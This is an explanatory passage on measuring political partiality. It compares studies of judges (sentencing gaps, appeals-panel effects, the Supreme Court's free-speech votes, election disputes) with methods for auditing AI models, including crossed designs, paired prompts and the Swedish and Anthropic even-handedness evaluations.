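"Republican" equals 1 if a Republican president appointed the judge and 0 otherwise, and "black" equals 1 if the defendant is black and 0 otherwise. The coefficient k is the racial gap among Democratic appointees, and d, the difference-in-differences, is the extra gap among Republican appointees. Democratic appointees sentenced black defendants to about 4.6 months more than similar non-black defendants. Republican appointees sentenced them to about 7.6 months more, so d is 3.0 months. The average sentence was 59 months.

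Neither the 4.6 nor the 7.6 months measures absolute partiality, because black defendants' cases may differ from other defendants' cases in ways the data omit. Cohen and Yang left out the official severity score of the offence because judges help to determine it through their findings on matters such as the weight of the drugs. Adding the score reduces d to 1.6 months, but it also removes any partiality that works through those findings.

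Republican appointees' general strictness does not fully explain the result. They gave longer sentences to everyone, but the increase was about 6.6 per cent for black defendants and 4.6 per cent for others. It is harder to say that party is the cause, because the lottery randomises which judge a defendant gets but not the judge's party, and Republican appointees are more often white and male. When Cohen and Yang allowed for judges' race, sex or experience as prosecutors, one at a time, d stayed between 3.0 and 3.4 months.

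Cases can also change after they are assigned. More than 95 per cent of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors know who the judge is while they bargain. They may offer different deals before different judges, so cases that were alike when assigned may differ by sentencing. Cohen and Yang accounted for some of the prosecutors' decisions, including charges that carry mandatory minimum sentences, and concluded that these did not fully explain the gap.

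A change in relative partiality doesn't show which group changed. In January 2005, the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Booker* made the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom. The difference between Republican and Democratic appointees' racial gaps in sentencing then grew from 2.4 to 4.7 months (p = 0.08 for the change). This happened because Democratic appointees reduced the extra time they gave black defendants, not because Republican appointees became harsher towards them. Similarly, a model's relative partiality can rise when a competitor updates the model used for comparison, even if its own developer has changed nothing.

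### Three judges on a panel

Appeals courts add a complication, because three judges decide each case together. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested three hypotheses about how they vote:

- **Ideological voting:** Republican and Democratic appointees vote differently in politically contested cases.
- **Ideological dampening:** a judge who sits with two appointees of the other party votes less in line with her own side.
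- **Ideological amplification:** a judge who sits with two appointees of her own party votes more in line with it.

They collected published decisions in 13 areas of law, mostly from the 1990s to 2002. The published total is 4,958 decisions, but this counts 470 sexual harassment cases twice, once on their own and once under sex discrimination. Without the repeats there are 4,488 decisions and 13,464 votes. The table gives the percentage of votes, and then of panel outcomes, for the position named in the first column. R and D stand for Republican and Democratic appointees, so RRD is a panel of two Republican appointees and one Democratic.

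| Area and position counted | R votes | D votes | RRR panels | RRD | RDD | DDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign finance: uphold the law | 28 | 46 | 23 | 30 | 35 | 80 |
| Affirmative action: uphold the plan | 48 | 74 | 37 | 50 | 83 | 85 |
| Environmental rules: against industry | 46 | 64 | 27 | 55 | 62 | 72 |
| Sex discrimination: for the plaintiff | 35 | 51 | 31 | 38 | 49 | 75 |
| Disability discrimination: for the plaintiff | 26 | 43 | 18 | 27 | 47 | 50 |
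| Company owners' liability for company debts: for the plaintiff | 27 | 41 | 23 | 29 | 37 | 56 |
| State interference with contracts: for the plaintiff | 24 | 30 | 16 | 26 | 32 | 50 |
| Race discrimination at work: for the plaintiff | 35 | 41 | 43 | 31 | 45 | 56 |
| Abortion: pro-choice | 49 | 70 | 53 | 51 | 62 | 78 |
| Death penalty: for the defendant | 20 | 42 | 18 | 22 | 38 | 33 |
| Limits on Congress's commerce power: uphold the law | 95 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
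| Criminal appeals: for the defendant | 33 | 36 | 31 | 31 | 40 | 34 |
| Government taking of property: for the owner | 23 | 20 | 26 | 17 | 24 | 25 |
| Average | 38 | 51 | 34 | 39 | 50 | 61 |

On average, Democratic appointees voted liberally 51 per cent of the time and Republican appointees 38 per cent. The parties of the other two judges on the panel mattered about as much as the judge's own. Judges of either party voted liberally 39 per cent of the time when they sat with two Republican appointees and 52 per cent when they sat with two Democratic ones.

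The pattern is clearer in the ten areas where the parties differed. Republican appointees cast liberal votes 30 per cent of the time when sitting with two other Republican appointees, 35 per cent with one appointee from each party, and 44 per cent with two Democratic appointees. Democratic appointees did so 45, 51 and 63 per cent of the time in the same three settings. A lone Republican appointee therefore cast liberal votes at almost the same rate as a lone Democratic appointee.

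In three areas, none of the hypotheses held. Party made no significant difference in criminal appeals or property cases. In the commerce cases the difference was statistically significant but trivial, since appointees of both parties upheld almost every law. The finding on criminal appeals comes from only three of the twelve regional appeals courts, which Sunstein and colleagues picked because they expected strong partisan splits there.

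In abortion and death penalty cases, judges voted along ideological lines, but their colleagues on the panel did not significantly influence their votes. In abortion cases, Republican appointees cast pro-choice votes 50 per cent of the time on all-Republican panels and 53 per cent of the time when sitting with two Democratic appointees. The rate for Democratic appointees ranged only from 68 to 73 per cent. Outcomes still varied with the panel, because panels with more Democratic appointees contain more judges who hold the pro-choice position.

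The evidence is weaker in some other areas. Neither effect was statistically significant in race discrimination cases or in campaign finance cases, where the sample of 55 was too small. Sunstein and colleagues had expected Republican appointees to be more sympathetic to claims that a state had interfered with contracts, but Democratic appointees supported these claims slightly more often. That difference was not significant, though the influence of the other judges on the panel was.

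Sunstein and colleagues wanted to study hard cases, so they chose controversial subjects and excluded unpublished decisions, which tend to be easy. Their averages shouldn't be read as estimates for all the cases the courts decide. The votes also measure lean rather than partiality, and the 13-point difference between the two groups doesn't show which of them, if either, is applying the law correctly.

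### Why votes on a panel are not independent

Three votes in one case contain less information than three votes in separate cases, for two reasons. The judges share the same facts, so a hopeless claim will lose all three votes. A judge's vote can also change because of who else sits on the case, which is called the panel effect. Random assignment helps to separate the two. If a lottery assigns cases to panels, a colleague's party is unrelated to the strength of the claim, so a systematic link between that party and a judge's vote comes from the colleague rather than the facts of the case.

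Both reasons reduce the effective size of a sample. If the votes within a panel have a correlation of ρ, three votes contain as much information as 3 / (1 + 2ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.15, and Sunstein's 13,464 votes would be equivalent to about 5,200 independent votes. A researcher who treats them all as independent will report margins of error that are too small.

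Panel effects also bias estimates of individual judges' leanings. A typical Republican appointee looks 14 points more liberal when sitting with two Democratic appointees than with two Republican ones. That gap is nearly as large as the 16-point difference between the parties' appointees on mixed panels. A judge's record therefore depends partly on who her colleagues are, and judges on courts dominated by one party's appointees will look closer to the local majority than they would if they decided alone.

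Simple majority rule cannot explain the outcomes either. In a 2003 draft, Sunstein and colleagues used the areas of law where panels differed to calculate what would happen if each judge voted independently at the average rate for her party. All-Democratic panels would reach liberal results 24 percentage points more often than all-Republican panels, but the actual difference was 35 points.

The simplest of several explanations for this is persuasion. A lone judge hears two colleagues' arguments and may conclude that they are right, or may treat the agreement of two competent lawyers as evidence in itself. Another explanation is deference, where the lone judge signs an opinion she still thinks is wrong because a dissent takes time to write, rarely changes the result and can strain relations with people she will work with for years. Judges are also said to have an unspoken bargain in which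 each lets minor disagreements pass if the others do the same.

The threat of dissent works in the opposite direction, from the lone judge to the majority. Two judges who would like to stretch the law may hold back if the third can expose them in a published dissent. The draft cites a study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller of cases in which courts were supposed to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of a statute. When Republican appointees could be expected to dislike the agency's decision, panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee upheld it 62 per cent of the time, while all-Republican panels upheld it 33 per cent of the time. The Democratic appointee could not have outvoted her two colleagues, but we can't tell from these figures whether the threat of dissent restrained them or she persuaded them.

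Sunstein and colleagues also suggested group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other, as a possible explanation for why unified panels are so distinctive. The absence of a potential dissenter could also explain it. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013), by Epstein, Landes and Posner, found no group polarization in an analysis that included Sunstein's data.

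Court records show how a judge finally voted, but seldom what she thought before or after talking to her colleagues, so the records look the same whether she was persuaded or disagreed and kept quiet. The results for abortion and the death penalty fit either explanation, because strong convictions make a person both harder to persuade and more willing to dissent.

### Whether panels are really random

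All of this assumes that courts assign judges at random, and for a long time scholars accepted the courts' claim that they did. Chilton and Levy (2015) tested the assumption in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, using the calendars of all twelve regional appeals courts from September 2008 to August 2013. The calendars listed 10,364 panels that heard oral argument. For each court and year, Chilton and Levy simulated the same number of panels by drawing judges at random, in proportion to how often each had actually sat. They repeated this 100,000 times, producing more than a billion artificial panels.

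Chilton and Levy compared how many real and simulated panels had zero, one, two or three Republican appointees. Real panels differed from simulated ones at their chosen threshold, a p-value below 0.1, in four courts: the District of Columbia, Second, Eighth and Ninth Circuits. In the District of Columbia, 119 panels had exactly one Republican appointee, compared with an average of 103 in the simulations, and 240 had two, compared with 261.

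That threshold is lenient, and with twelve courts about one should cross it by luck. But four or more would cross it by luck only about 3 per cent of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The departures were small and could easily come from ordinary scheduling, such as holidays, judges withdrawing from cases, or semi-retired judges choosing when to sit.

Interviews support this innocent explanation. For *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2017), Levy studied five of the courts and interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators. She calls strictly random selection "a myth". The people who set the calendars tried to vary which judges sat together, but they also considered efficiency and how well colleagues got on, and no two courts did it the same way.

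Nonrandom panels are a bigger problem for some comparisons than for others. Chilton and Levy tested how judges are grouped into panels, not how cases are assigned to those panels. If a clerk forms panels by hand but distributes the cases blindly, Republican and Democratic appointees still face similar cases and can still be compared. The evidence for panel effects is more vulnerable. If moderate Republican appointees sat with Democratic appointees more often, perhaps because they got on well, Republican appointees would look more liberal on those panels even if no judge influenced another. The small departures from randomness that Chilton and Levy found are unlikely to produce a 14-point difference by themselves, but they tested only for party and could not detect sorting among judges of the same party.

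### Giving every request to every model

An AI auditor often doesn't need random assignment, because the auditor can send the same prompt to any number of models, whereas a court cannot try the same case afresh before each judge. In this crossed design, every decision-maker decides every case, so the caseloads are identical. Random assignment only makes them similar on average.

Giving both models the same requests also reduces noise. In the example of models A and B, each model received its own 200 requests, and the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points at the 95 per cent level. If both models instead answered the same 200 requests and disagreed on only 20, the fewest that could produce those totals, the margin would fall to about 8 points with half as many requests. This advantage shrinks as the models disagree more for reasons unrelated to politics.

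*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Chalmers study of the Swedish election, used this design at full scale. It covered 107 policy proposals, 97 from three popular Swedish voter guides and 10 that the researchers added. Each proposal was combined with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a letter, and with three framings, which called the proposal a good idea, a bad idea or neither. All six models received each of the resulting 24,717 prompts (107 × 77 × 3).

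A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer on a five-step scale from wholly supportive to wholly opposed, with a separate label for refusals. Bruinsma and colleagues converted the scale to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each model and proposal, using only the prompts without a stated opinion.

Two of the proposals allow a difference-in-differences comparison. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. On the first, Grok scored −0.46 and the other five models averaged +0.83. On the second, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Grok supported the conservative proposal 2.38 points more than the progressive one, while the others supported the two almost equally. The difference between Grok's gap and the others' is about 2.4 points, and the largest gap a single model can have is 4.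 A general tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes can't explain this difference, because the two proposals point in opposite political directions.

This is strong evidence that Grok leaned further to the right than the others on this subject, but it doesn't show that the other five were neutral. Because every model received the same prompts, wording can't explain the differences between them, but it can still push all of them in one direction. When the prompt stated no opinion, none of the six mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. That may be due more to the prompts than to the models. In the example Bruinsma and colleagues give, the "neutral" version asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support.

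Comparisons with the parties were less conclusive. All six models' positions were numerically closest to the Social Democrats', but Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

The study also came close to measuring partiality. The models wrote against a proposal 97 to 99 per cent of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea, and in favour 83 to 93 per cent of the time when the prompt called it a good idea. These averages mix left-wing and right-wing proposals, so they show only that the models followed the prompt more often when it opposed a proposal than when it supported one. The party positions in the same dataset could be used to sort the proposals by political side and check whether each model followed prompts favouring the left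 as often as prompts favouring the right.

Even a crossed design can have missing data. The models returned 1,952 blank answers, and 1,720 of these came from DeepSeek, nearly all because it reached the length limit. This left DeepSeek with usable answers to only 93 per cent of the prompts. If it reached the limit more often on some kinds of task than on others, its average covers a slightly different mix of tasks from the other models' averages. Comparing the models only on prompts that all six answered would fix this, but it would also leave out whatever made the missing prompts difficult.

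The models also share a grader, Gemini Flash. If it grades every model's texts a little too favourably, comparisons between the models hardly change, but they do change if it grades Gemini's own texts differently from the rest. As a check, Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 answers for two people to code independently, though the coding is not yet complete.

### Where models still need a lottery

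A crossed design works when the auditor can repeat the request exactly. This is difficult in ongoing conversations because a user's second message depends on the first answer, so conversations with two models soon diverge even if they start with the same question. Chalmers University of Technology notes that its researchers tested models in isolation and left out users' earlier questions and answers, which can influence a chatbot's replies in everyday use.

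To compare models in a live product, a company can assign users to them at random, much as a court assigns defendants to judges. It should count each user under the model originally assigned, even if the user later switches or leaves. Otherwise, conservatives who disliked a model's first answers might drop out of its results, and the model would look fairer than it was. Ideally, users would not know which model they have, because they could adapt their requests to it, as prosecutors adapt their plea offers to a judge. Outside researchers usually can't control the assignment, but they can run a field audit through volunteers' accounts.

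Some services use a router, a program that decides which of several models will answer each request. A router that sends long or difficult questions to a stronger model does not give each model a random caseload. If right-wing users write shorter prompts, they will get the weaker model more often, and the service could treat the two sides differently even if each model is even-handed. An audit of the service should leave the router on, because users experience its effects, but an audit of the models should bypass it or assign a share of requests at random.

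Auditors should also randomise the order of answers and prompts. A grader who compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, so each side's answer should come first about half the time. Bruinsma and colleagues, who gathered their answers over two weeks, point out that a model's name can refer to different versions at different times. Shuffling the prompts prevents an auditor from mistaking an update for partiality, which could happen if all the left-coded prompts were sent in the first week and the right-coded ones in the second.

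### Panels of AI agents and graders

Panel effects matter when models work together, for example when several AI graders discuss an answer before scoring it. Suppose each of three graders correctly recognises slant 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. But if two of them copy the third, the vote is right only 80 per cent of the time, even though it is always unanimous. An auditor who sees only the final scores might take that unanimity as a sign of reliability.

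Auditors should therefore record each grader's score before it sees any others. This keeps the graders from directly influencing one another, but they may still make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. Using graders from rival companies, as the Princeton researchers did for their election study, may reduce these shared mistakes. Discussion can still be useful if one grader spots something the others missed, and auditors who keep the first scores can check whether the discussion improved them.

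An auditor can also run an experiment that courts can't, by having the same grader score an answer alone, then in a fresh session with two other graders' scores, and then in another with their scores and reasons. If the grader's score moves as far towards invented scores without reasons as it does towards real ones with reasons, it is deferring to numbers. If its score moves only when it sees good reasons, persuasion is the better explanation. To test the effect of threatened dissent, the auditor can tell two graders that a third will publish any objection and see whether their joint score changes. Repeating these tests with different combinations of models would show how each model scores the same answers alone and alongside others.

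## Reversing the party while keeping the request the same

Giving every model the same requests makes the models comparable, but it doesn't show whether the left's requests were as good as the right's. A more direct test of partiality changes only the side a request serves. In a 2012 experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the same video of a demonstration. They told half the viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the rest that the protesters wanted gay soldiers to be able to serve openly and were outside a military recruitment centre. Liberals saw the anti-abortion protest as violent and the gay-rights protest as peaceful, and conservatives saw the reverse.

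Courts never hear the same case twice with the politics reversed, so researchers have to compare different cases that raise a similar legal question. People auditing an AI model can write both versions of a request themselves, but they have to make sure the versions otherwise match.

### Speech that justices like and dislike

In *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?* (2018), Epstein, Parker and Segal looked for Kahan's pattern in the Supreme Court's free-speech cases. Since the 1940s, most political scientists had assumed that liberal justices favour free expression and conservative justices favour regulating it, whoever is speaking. Justices with in-group bias would instead tend to favour speakers from their own political group.

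| | Liberal speech | Conservative speech |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal justice | Both theories predict a vote for the speaker | Usual theory: for the speaker. In-group bias: against |
| Conservative justice | Both theories predict a vote against the speaker | Usual theory: against the speaker. In-group bias: for |

The theories make different predictions only about conservative speech. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), for example, the Boy Scouts claimed that the First Amendment, which protects free expression, allowed them to exclude a gay man. The five conservative justices accepted the claim and the four liberals rejected it, as in-group bias would predict.

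Epstein and colleagues collected the free-expression cases that the Court decided after oral argument in its annual terms from 1953 to 2014. This gave them 4,644 votes by 33 justices in 530 cases. They recorded whether each vote supported the free-speech claim, and whether the speech was liberal (such as a protest against war) or conservative (such as a protest against abortion). About three-quarters of the votes concerned liberal speech.

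They measured ideology with Segal-Cover scores, which researchers derive from newspaper editorials about each nominee before confirmation. The scores run from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal). As a check, they used Martin-Quinn scores, which come from the justices' own votes. To avoid circularity, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn recalculated these scores without the free-speech cases. Using them did not change the conclusions.

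The statistical model is hierarchical, which means that it treats votes as grouped within cases and gives each case its own baseline level of support. This allows for the fact that votes in the same case are not independent. Without its other terms, the equation is

log-odds of a vote for the speaker = c + k × ideology + s × liberal + d × (ideology × liberal).

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where 0 means 50 per cent and higher numbers mean a higher chance. The baseline is c, and "liberal" equals 1 for liberal speech and 0 for conservative speech. The interaction, d, measures how much more a justice's ideology matters when the speech is liberal. It corresponds to the difference-in-differences in Cohen and Yang's sentencing study.

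Epstein and colleagues estimated k at −0.19, s at −1.85 and d at 4.40, with a 95 per cent interval for d of 3.4 to 5.4. Switching from conservative to liberal speech therefore changes the log-odds by −1.85 + 4.40 × ideology, which is −1.85 for a justice at the conservative end of the scale and +2.55 for one at the liberal end. In one set of predictions, the most liberal justices support liberal speech 92 per cent of the time and conservative speech 52 per cent. The most conservative justices support liberal speech 12 per cent of the time and conservative speech 45 per cent.

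Those predictions assume that the speaker is challenging a liberal law, which the study defines as one that tends to restrict conservative speech. Liberal speakers therefore seldom challenge such laws. The raw percentages of votes for the speaker don't rely on this assumption and are less dramatic.

| Justices | Liberal speech | Conservative speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (score below 0.4) | 37.6% | 57.1% | 19.5 points, favouring conservative speech |
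| Moderate (0.4 to 0.59) | 37.7% | 54.7% | 17.0 points, favouring conservative speech |
| Liberal (0.6 and above) | 76.3% | 54.7% | 21.6 points, favouring liberal speech |

The liberal and conservative justices' gaps differ by 41 points, but this only measures how partial the two groups were relative to each other. If the moderates were neutral and conservative speakers had better cases, the conservative justices were nearly neutral too, and the liberals favoured their own side by almost 39 points. The hierarchical model, which adjusts for features of the cases, predicts that a justice who scores 0.42 (1.85 ÷ 4.40) would support both kinds of speech equally. By that standard, both wings were partial. The evidence that the two wings differed is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which was further from neutral.

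### The dispute over coding

All of this depends on someone deciding which speech is liberal. In May 2014 the *New York Times* reported on an earlier version of the study, which covered 516 cases up to the 2010 term. Antonin Scalia had supported 65 per cent of conservative speakers' claims and 21 per cent of liberal speakers' claims, compared with 64 and 15 per cent for John Roberts and 54 and 9 per cent for Samuel Alito. Among the liberals, John Paul Stevens significantly favoured liberal speakers, but Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and David Souter showed no significant difference. Several commentators concluded that the Court's conservatives were more biased than its liberals.

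Law professor Todd Pettys (2015), in *Free Expression, In-Group Bias, and the Court's Conservatives*, checked about a quarter of the cases and found many problems. Some cases involved no free-speech claim. In one, a man lost his job at a Navy facility after he failed to get a security clearance because of criminal convictions and a history of alcohol problems. The dataset listed him as a liberal speaker.

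Another case, *Washington State Grange v. Washington State Republican Party* (2008), concerned a law that let candidates state a party preference on the ballot even if the party didn't endorse them. The dataset listed the speaker as conservative, but the Democratic and Libertarian parties had joined the Republicans in challenging the law. The dataset also recorded Alito as voting for the parties when he had voted against them.

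One wrong vote matters a great deal in a short record. Judging by the percentages, Alito had voted on only 11 claims by liberal speakers and 13 by conservative ones, so correcting that vote alone cuts his support for conservative speakers from 54 to 46 per cent. After reviewing both men's records, Pettys concluded that there might be no evidence of bias for Alito, and that the evidence for Roberts might rest on one or two votes.

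Epstein, Parker and Segal (2014), in *A Response to a Critique of Our Study on In-Group Bias*, counted 36 challenges to their coding and rejected 29 as disagreements rather than errors. They accepted the rest, made 15 corrections in seven cases and reran the analysis. The interaction rose slightly, from 3.38 to 3.53. Alito's gap narrowed from 45 to 37 points, while Roberts's widened from 49 to 57.

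The overall result survived, which isn't surprising. Each case has one label for all nine justices, so random mislabelling weakens the contrast between liberal and conservative justices and seldom creates one. It would be worse if coders labelled ambiguous speech conservative because conservative justices had supported it. There is no evidence that they did, but ruling it out would require coders who don't know how the justices voted.

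The published version classifies the message instead of the speaker. Epstein and colleagues still count the *Grange* speech as conservative, because the parties were attacking a law that gave voters more say. That label may fit the cause, but the Democratic Party is hard to see as part of a conservative justice's in-group. When they classified speakers instead, about 81 per cent of the votes they could still use kept the same label, and the interaction fell from 4.40 to 3.15. It was 3.52 when they used only the 251 cases that raised no other legal issue.

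A further check excluded votes that the study coded differently from the Supreme Court Database, the standard dataset on the Court. Some of these votes came from cases about abortion protests, which the database classifies as disputes about abortion rather than speech. The interaction fell to 2.87, still well above zero. But in this version liberal justices were significantly more protective of conservative speech than conservative justices were, which the main analysis did not find. The claim that liberals give conservative speech no extra protection is therefore less secure than the claim that both wings respond to the politics of the message.

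Carolyn Shapiro (2015), in *Numbers, Motivated Reasoning, and Empirical Legal Scholarship*, questions the explanation for the pattern more than the pattern itself. She argues that hard cases force justices to weigh free speech against other values, and that their ideology can affect this weighing without them favouring a group. Conservative justices generally vote against limits on campaign spending whoever brings the case, and Alito supported a Democratic claimant in one such case. Scalia openly argued that abortion protesters had a special need to reach individual women because the Court had ruled out banning abortion through ordinary politics. Shapiro also objects to treating support for speech claims as permanently liberal, since in campaign finance it is now the conservative position.

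When Epstein and colleagues reclassified campaign finance laws from neutral to liberal, they got nearly the same result, but this doesn't answer Shapiro's main point. People protesting outside a clinic and people protesting outside a recruitment centre may both invoke free speech, but the competing interests are different. In Kahan's experiment the protesters' conduct was identical, whereas in the court cases both the conduct and the competing interests varied.

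The difference between liberal and conservative justices is well established, at least over the whole period. It is unclear whether it comes from sympathy for certain people or from a view about which interests justify limiting speech. The study is weak evidence about individual justices with short records, and the interaction was not statistically significant in the 42 cases from the Roberts Court alone.

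### Election disputes between candidates

Election lawsuits between candidates come closer to separating party from ideology. A ruling that officials must count late ballots may help a Democrat in one county and a Republican in another. As in the ballot cases before Adams and Baker, a consistent view of the law can't explain why a judge would side with her own party both times.

Shepherd and Kang's *Partisan Justice* studies such disputes in state courts from 2005 to 2014 and argues that the need to raise campaign money pushes judges to favour their own party. In disputes where ideology mattered little, Republican judges showed more party loyalty than Democratic judges, and appointed judges behaved much like elected ones. Among elected Republican judges, loyalty rose with the amount of money they received from the party, but this link disappeared for judges in their last term before retirement,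 who no longer needed campaign funds. That suggests the money itself had some influence, because if parties had merely given more to judges who were already loyal, the link should have lasted until those judges retired.

The finding that Republican judges were more loyal is harder to interpret, because it depends on how strong the two parties' cases were. Suppose an impartial judge would side with Republican candidates 10 percentage points more often than with Democratic ones, and every judge shifts that gap 10 points toward her own party. Republican judges would then favour their party by 20 points and Democratic judges would show no gap, so Republican judges would look more loyal even though both groups were equally partial. Party loyalty itself is easier to establish, because case strength alone can't explain why Republican and Democratic judges respond differently to the same mix of disputes.

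Party and ideology are harder to separate in disputes about electoral maps, where a ruling can affect which party makes policy for a decade. A judge might support her party's map out of loyalty, or because she wants the policies the party would pass. *Redistricting and Party Loyalty in the State Supreme Courts* examines judges' votes in such cases from 1961 to 2022. Ideologically extreme judges were more likely to vote with their party, but only in states that appoint judges for life or choose them in partisan elections.

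### How Anthropic's paired prompts work

An AI auditor can ask a model for the same kind of help on behalf of each side. Anthropic's paired prompts cover 150 topics in US politics, such as education policy and police reform, with nine kinds of task for each. The tasks include persuasive essays, assessments of evidence, funny stories and questions about the model's opinion. This gives 1,350 pairs, and the model under test answers both prompts in each.

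A grader then compares the two answers using criteria described in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical guide to the test. It judges arguments on persuasiveness and the quality of their evidence; creative writing on originality, execution and how engaging it is; and analysis on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. It must then decide whether answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are similarly helpful.

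The grader is itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original test, so it assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it gives one. If the probability of "similarly helpful" passes 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed. The headline figure is

even-handedness score = even-handed pairs ÷ all pairs.

This calculation discards the direction of any imbalance. A model that fails 68 of the 1,350 pairs scores about 95 per cent, whether 34 failures favour each side or all 68 favour the left. It also discards the size, since a pair counts as one failure whether one essay is slightly better or vastly better than the other. An auditor can recover the direction by labelling each prompt left or right and counting how often each side got the better answer. The score doesn't need these labels, so disputes like the one Pettys had with Epstein and colleagues can't affect it.

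The other two measures concern individual answers. The grader rates on a five-point scale how much each answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, for example with counterarguments or caveats, and similarly judges whether the model refused. Anthropic averages both measures across the two sides. A 5 per cent refusal rate could therefore mean that the model refused 5 per cent of requests from each side, or 10 per cent from one side and none from the other.

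The main score should catch most one-sided refusals, because the side that got an answer received more help. But a model that refuses both requests treats them equally, so a high score is only reassuring if the refusal rate is low. Graders can also miss less obvious refusals. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

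### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic published scores for six models that newer ones have since replaced. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66. Llama 4 also refused most often, 9 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.1 refused 5 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 3 per cent and Grok 4 almost never. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46 per cent of its answers.

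The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Anthropic tested the Claude models with a system prompt (instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The prompt came from Claude's consumer app and included instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may come from the instructions rather than the models themselves.

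More recent scores are close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports tests with and without the system prompt. Without it, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. In a set of 1,350 pairs, that means about 23 failures instead of 69. The improvement came on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent.

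With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from an automated news site, reports that in October Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 and two smaller models an even-handedness score of 99 per cent. The site also tested two Claude models on 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, using a grader from another company, which found the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. The test had too few pairs to confirm a figure of 99 per cent and a different design from Anthropic's, but its results show no sign of a large imbalance.

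### When two requests are equivalent

The study of justices and the paired prompts both reverse the politics of a request, but they rely on different assumptions. Epstein and colleagues compared many justices with one another, so it didn't matter much if conservative speakers had stronger cases on average. However, the comparison could show only how partial the justices were relative to each other.

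A paired prompt compares two answers from one model, so it can be used to estimate absolute partiality, but only if m, the gap due to merit, is zero. Here, m is zero if both requests are equally easy to fulfil well.

Anthropic illustrates its method with the two parties' healthcare policies, and a sound pair on that subject might be:

- "Write a 300-word essay arguing that the Democratic Party's healthcare policies are better than the Republican Party's."
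- "Write a 300-word essay arguing that the Republican Party's healthcare policies are better than the Democratic Party's."

The task, the length and the strength of the claim are the same in both requests, and supporters of each party would recognise the position as their own. Even here m may not be exactly zero, because one party may have published a more detailed plan, which gives the writer more to work with.

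Now consider a faulty pair:

- "Write a persuasive essay arguing that we should do more to protect children from gun violence."
- "Write a persuasive essay arguing that people should be able to buy guns without a background check."

Hardly anyone opposes protecting children, so the first essay can appeal to a shared goal without defending any particular law. The second has to defend a specific policy, which the prompt describes much as an opponent would. An even-handed writer might produce essays worth 9 and 6 out of 10, and a grader would wrongly mark the pair as a failure. The mismatch can also hide partiality, because a model that favours gun owners by 3 points would produce two equally good essays and pass.

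A better version would ask for two essays, one arguing that the law should require a background check for every private gun sale and one arguing that it should not. This removes the difference in wording and scope, though one side may still have better evidence.

Even a sound pair of requests about policy can't separate party from ideology. If a model writes a weaker essay for Republican healthcare policies, it may be reacting to the party's name or to the policies. An auditor can isolate the effect of the name by keeping the substance constant, as in the candidate lawsuits. For example, the auditor could request a fundraising letter for a Democrat running for county treasurer who promises to publish the accounts online, then the same letter for a Republican with the same promise. If one letter is consistently better, only the party label can explain it. However, this test doesn't measure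 how the model handles the policies on which the parties disagree.

Auditors can look for faulty pairs before testing any model by asking supporters of each side whether their side's prompt states their position fairly and whether the two requests are equally difficult. They can also run the pairs on several models and examine any pair where almost every model does better on the same side. The pair may be badly matched, but the models may also share a bias, so auditors should rewrite a suspicious pair and test it again before dropping it.

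A score of 98.3 per cent is also indirect evidence. If many of Anthropic's pairs were as lopsided as the gun example, an even-handed model would fail more than 23 of them. So either such pairs are rare or the grader doesn't detect differences of that size.

### What a high score leaves open

A model can help both sides equally and still favor one when asked for its own view. It might write equally good essays for and against abortion rights, but tell users who ask that it supports those rights. The paired prompts include questions that begin "would you support", but the grader judges how helpful the two answers are, not whether they reveal a preference. The pair could pass if the model clearly explained both why it supports abortion rights and why it doesn't support a ban.

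Other tests check for a political lean by making models agree or disagree with short political statements. In the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, one participant argues that such tests reveal latent tendencies, but that what users see depends on how well the model compensates for them. If so, a model could show a strong lean on a questionnaire and still score well on paired prompts, and both results could be correct.

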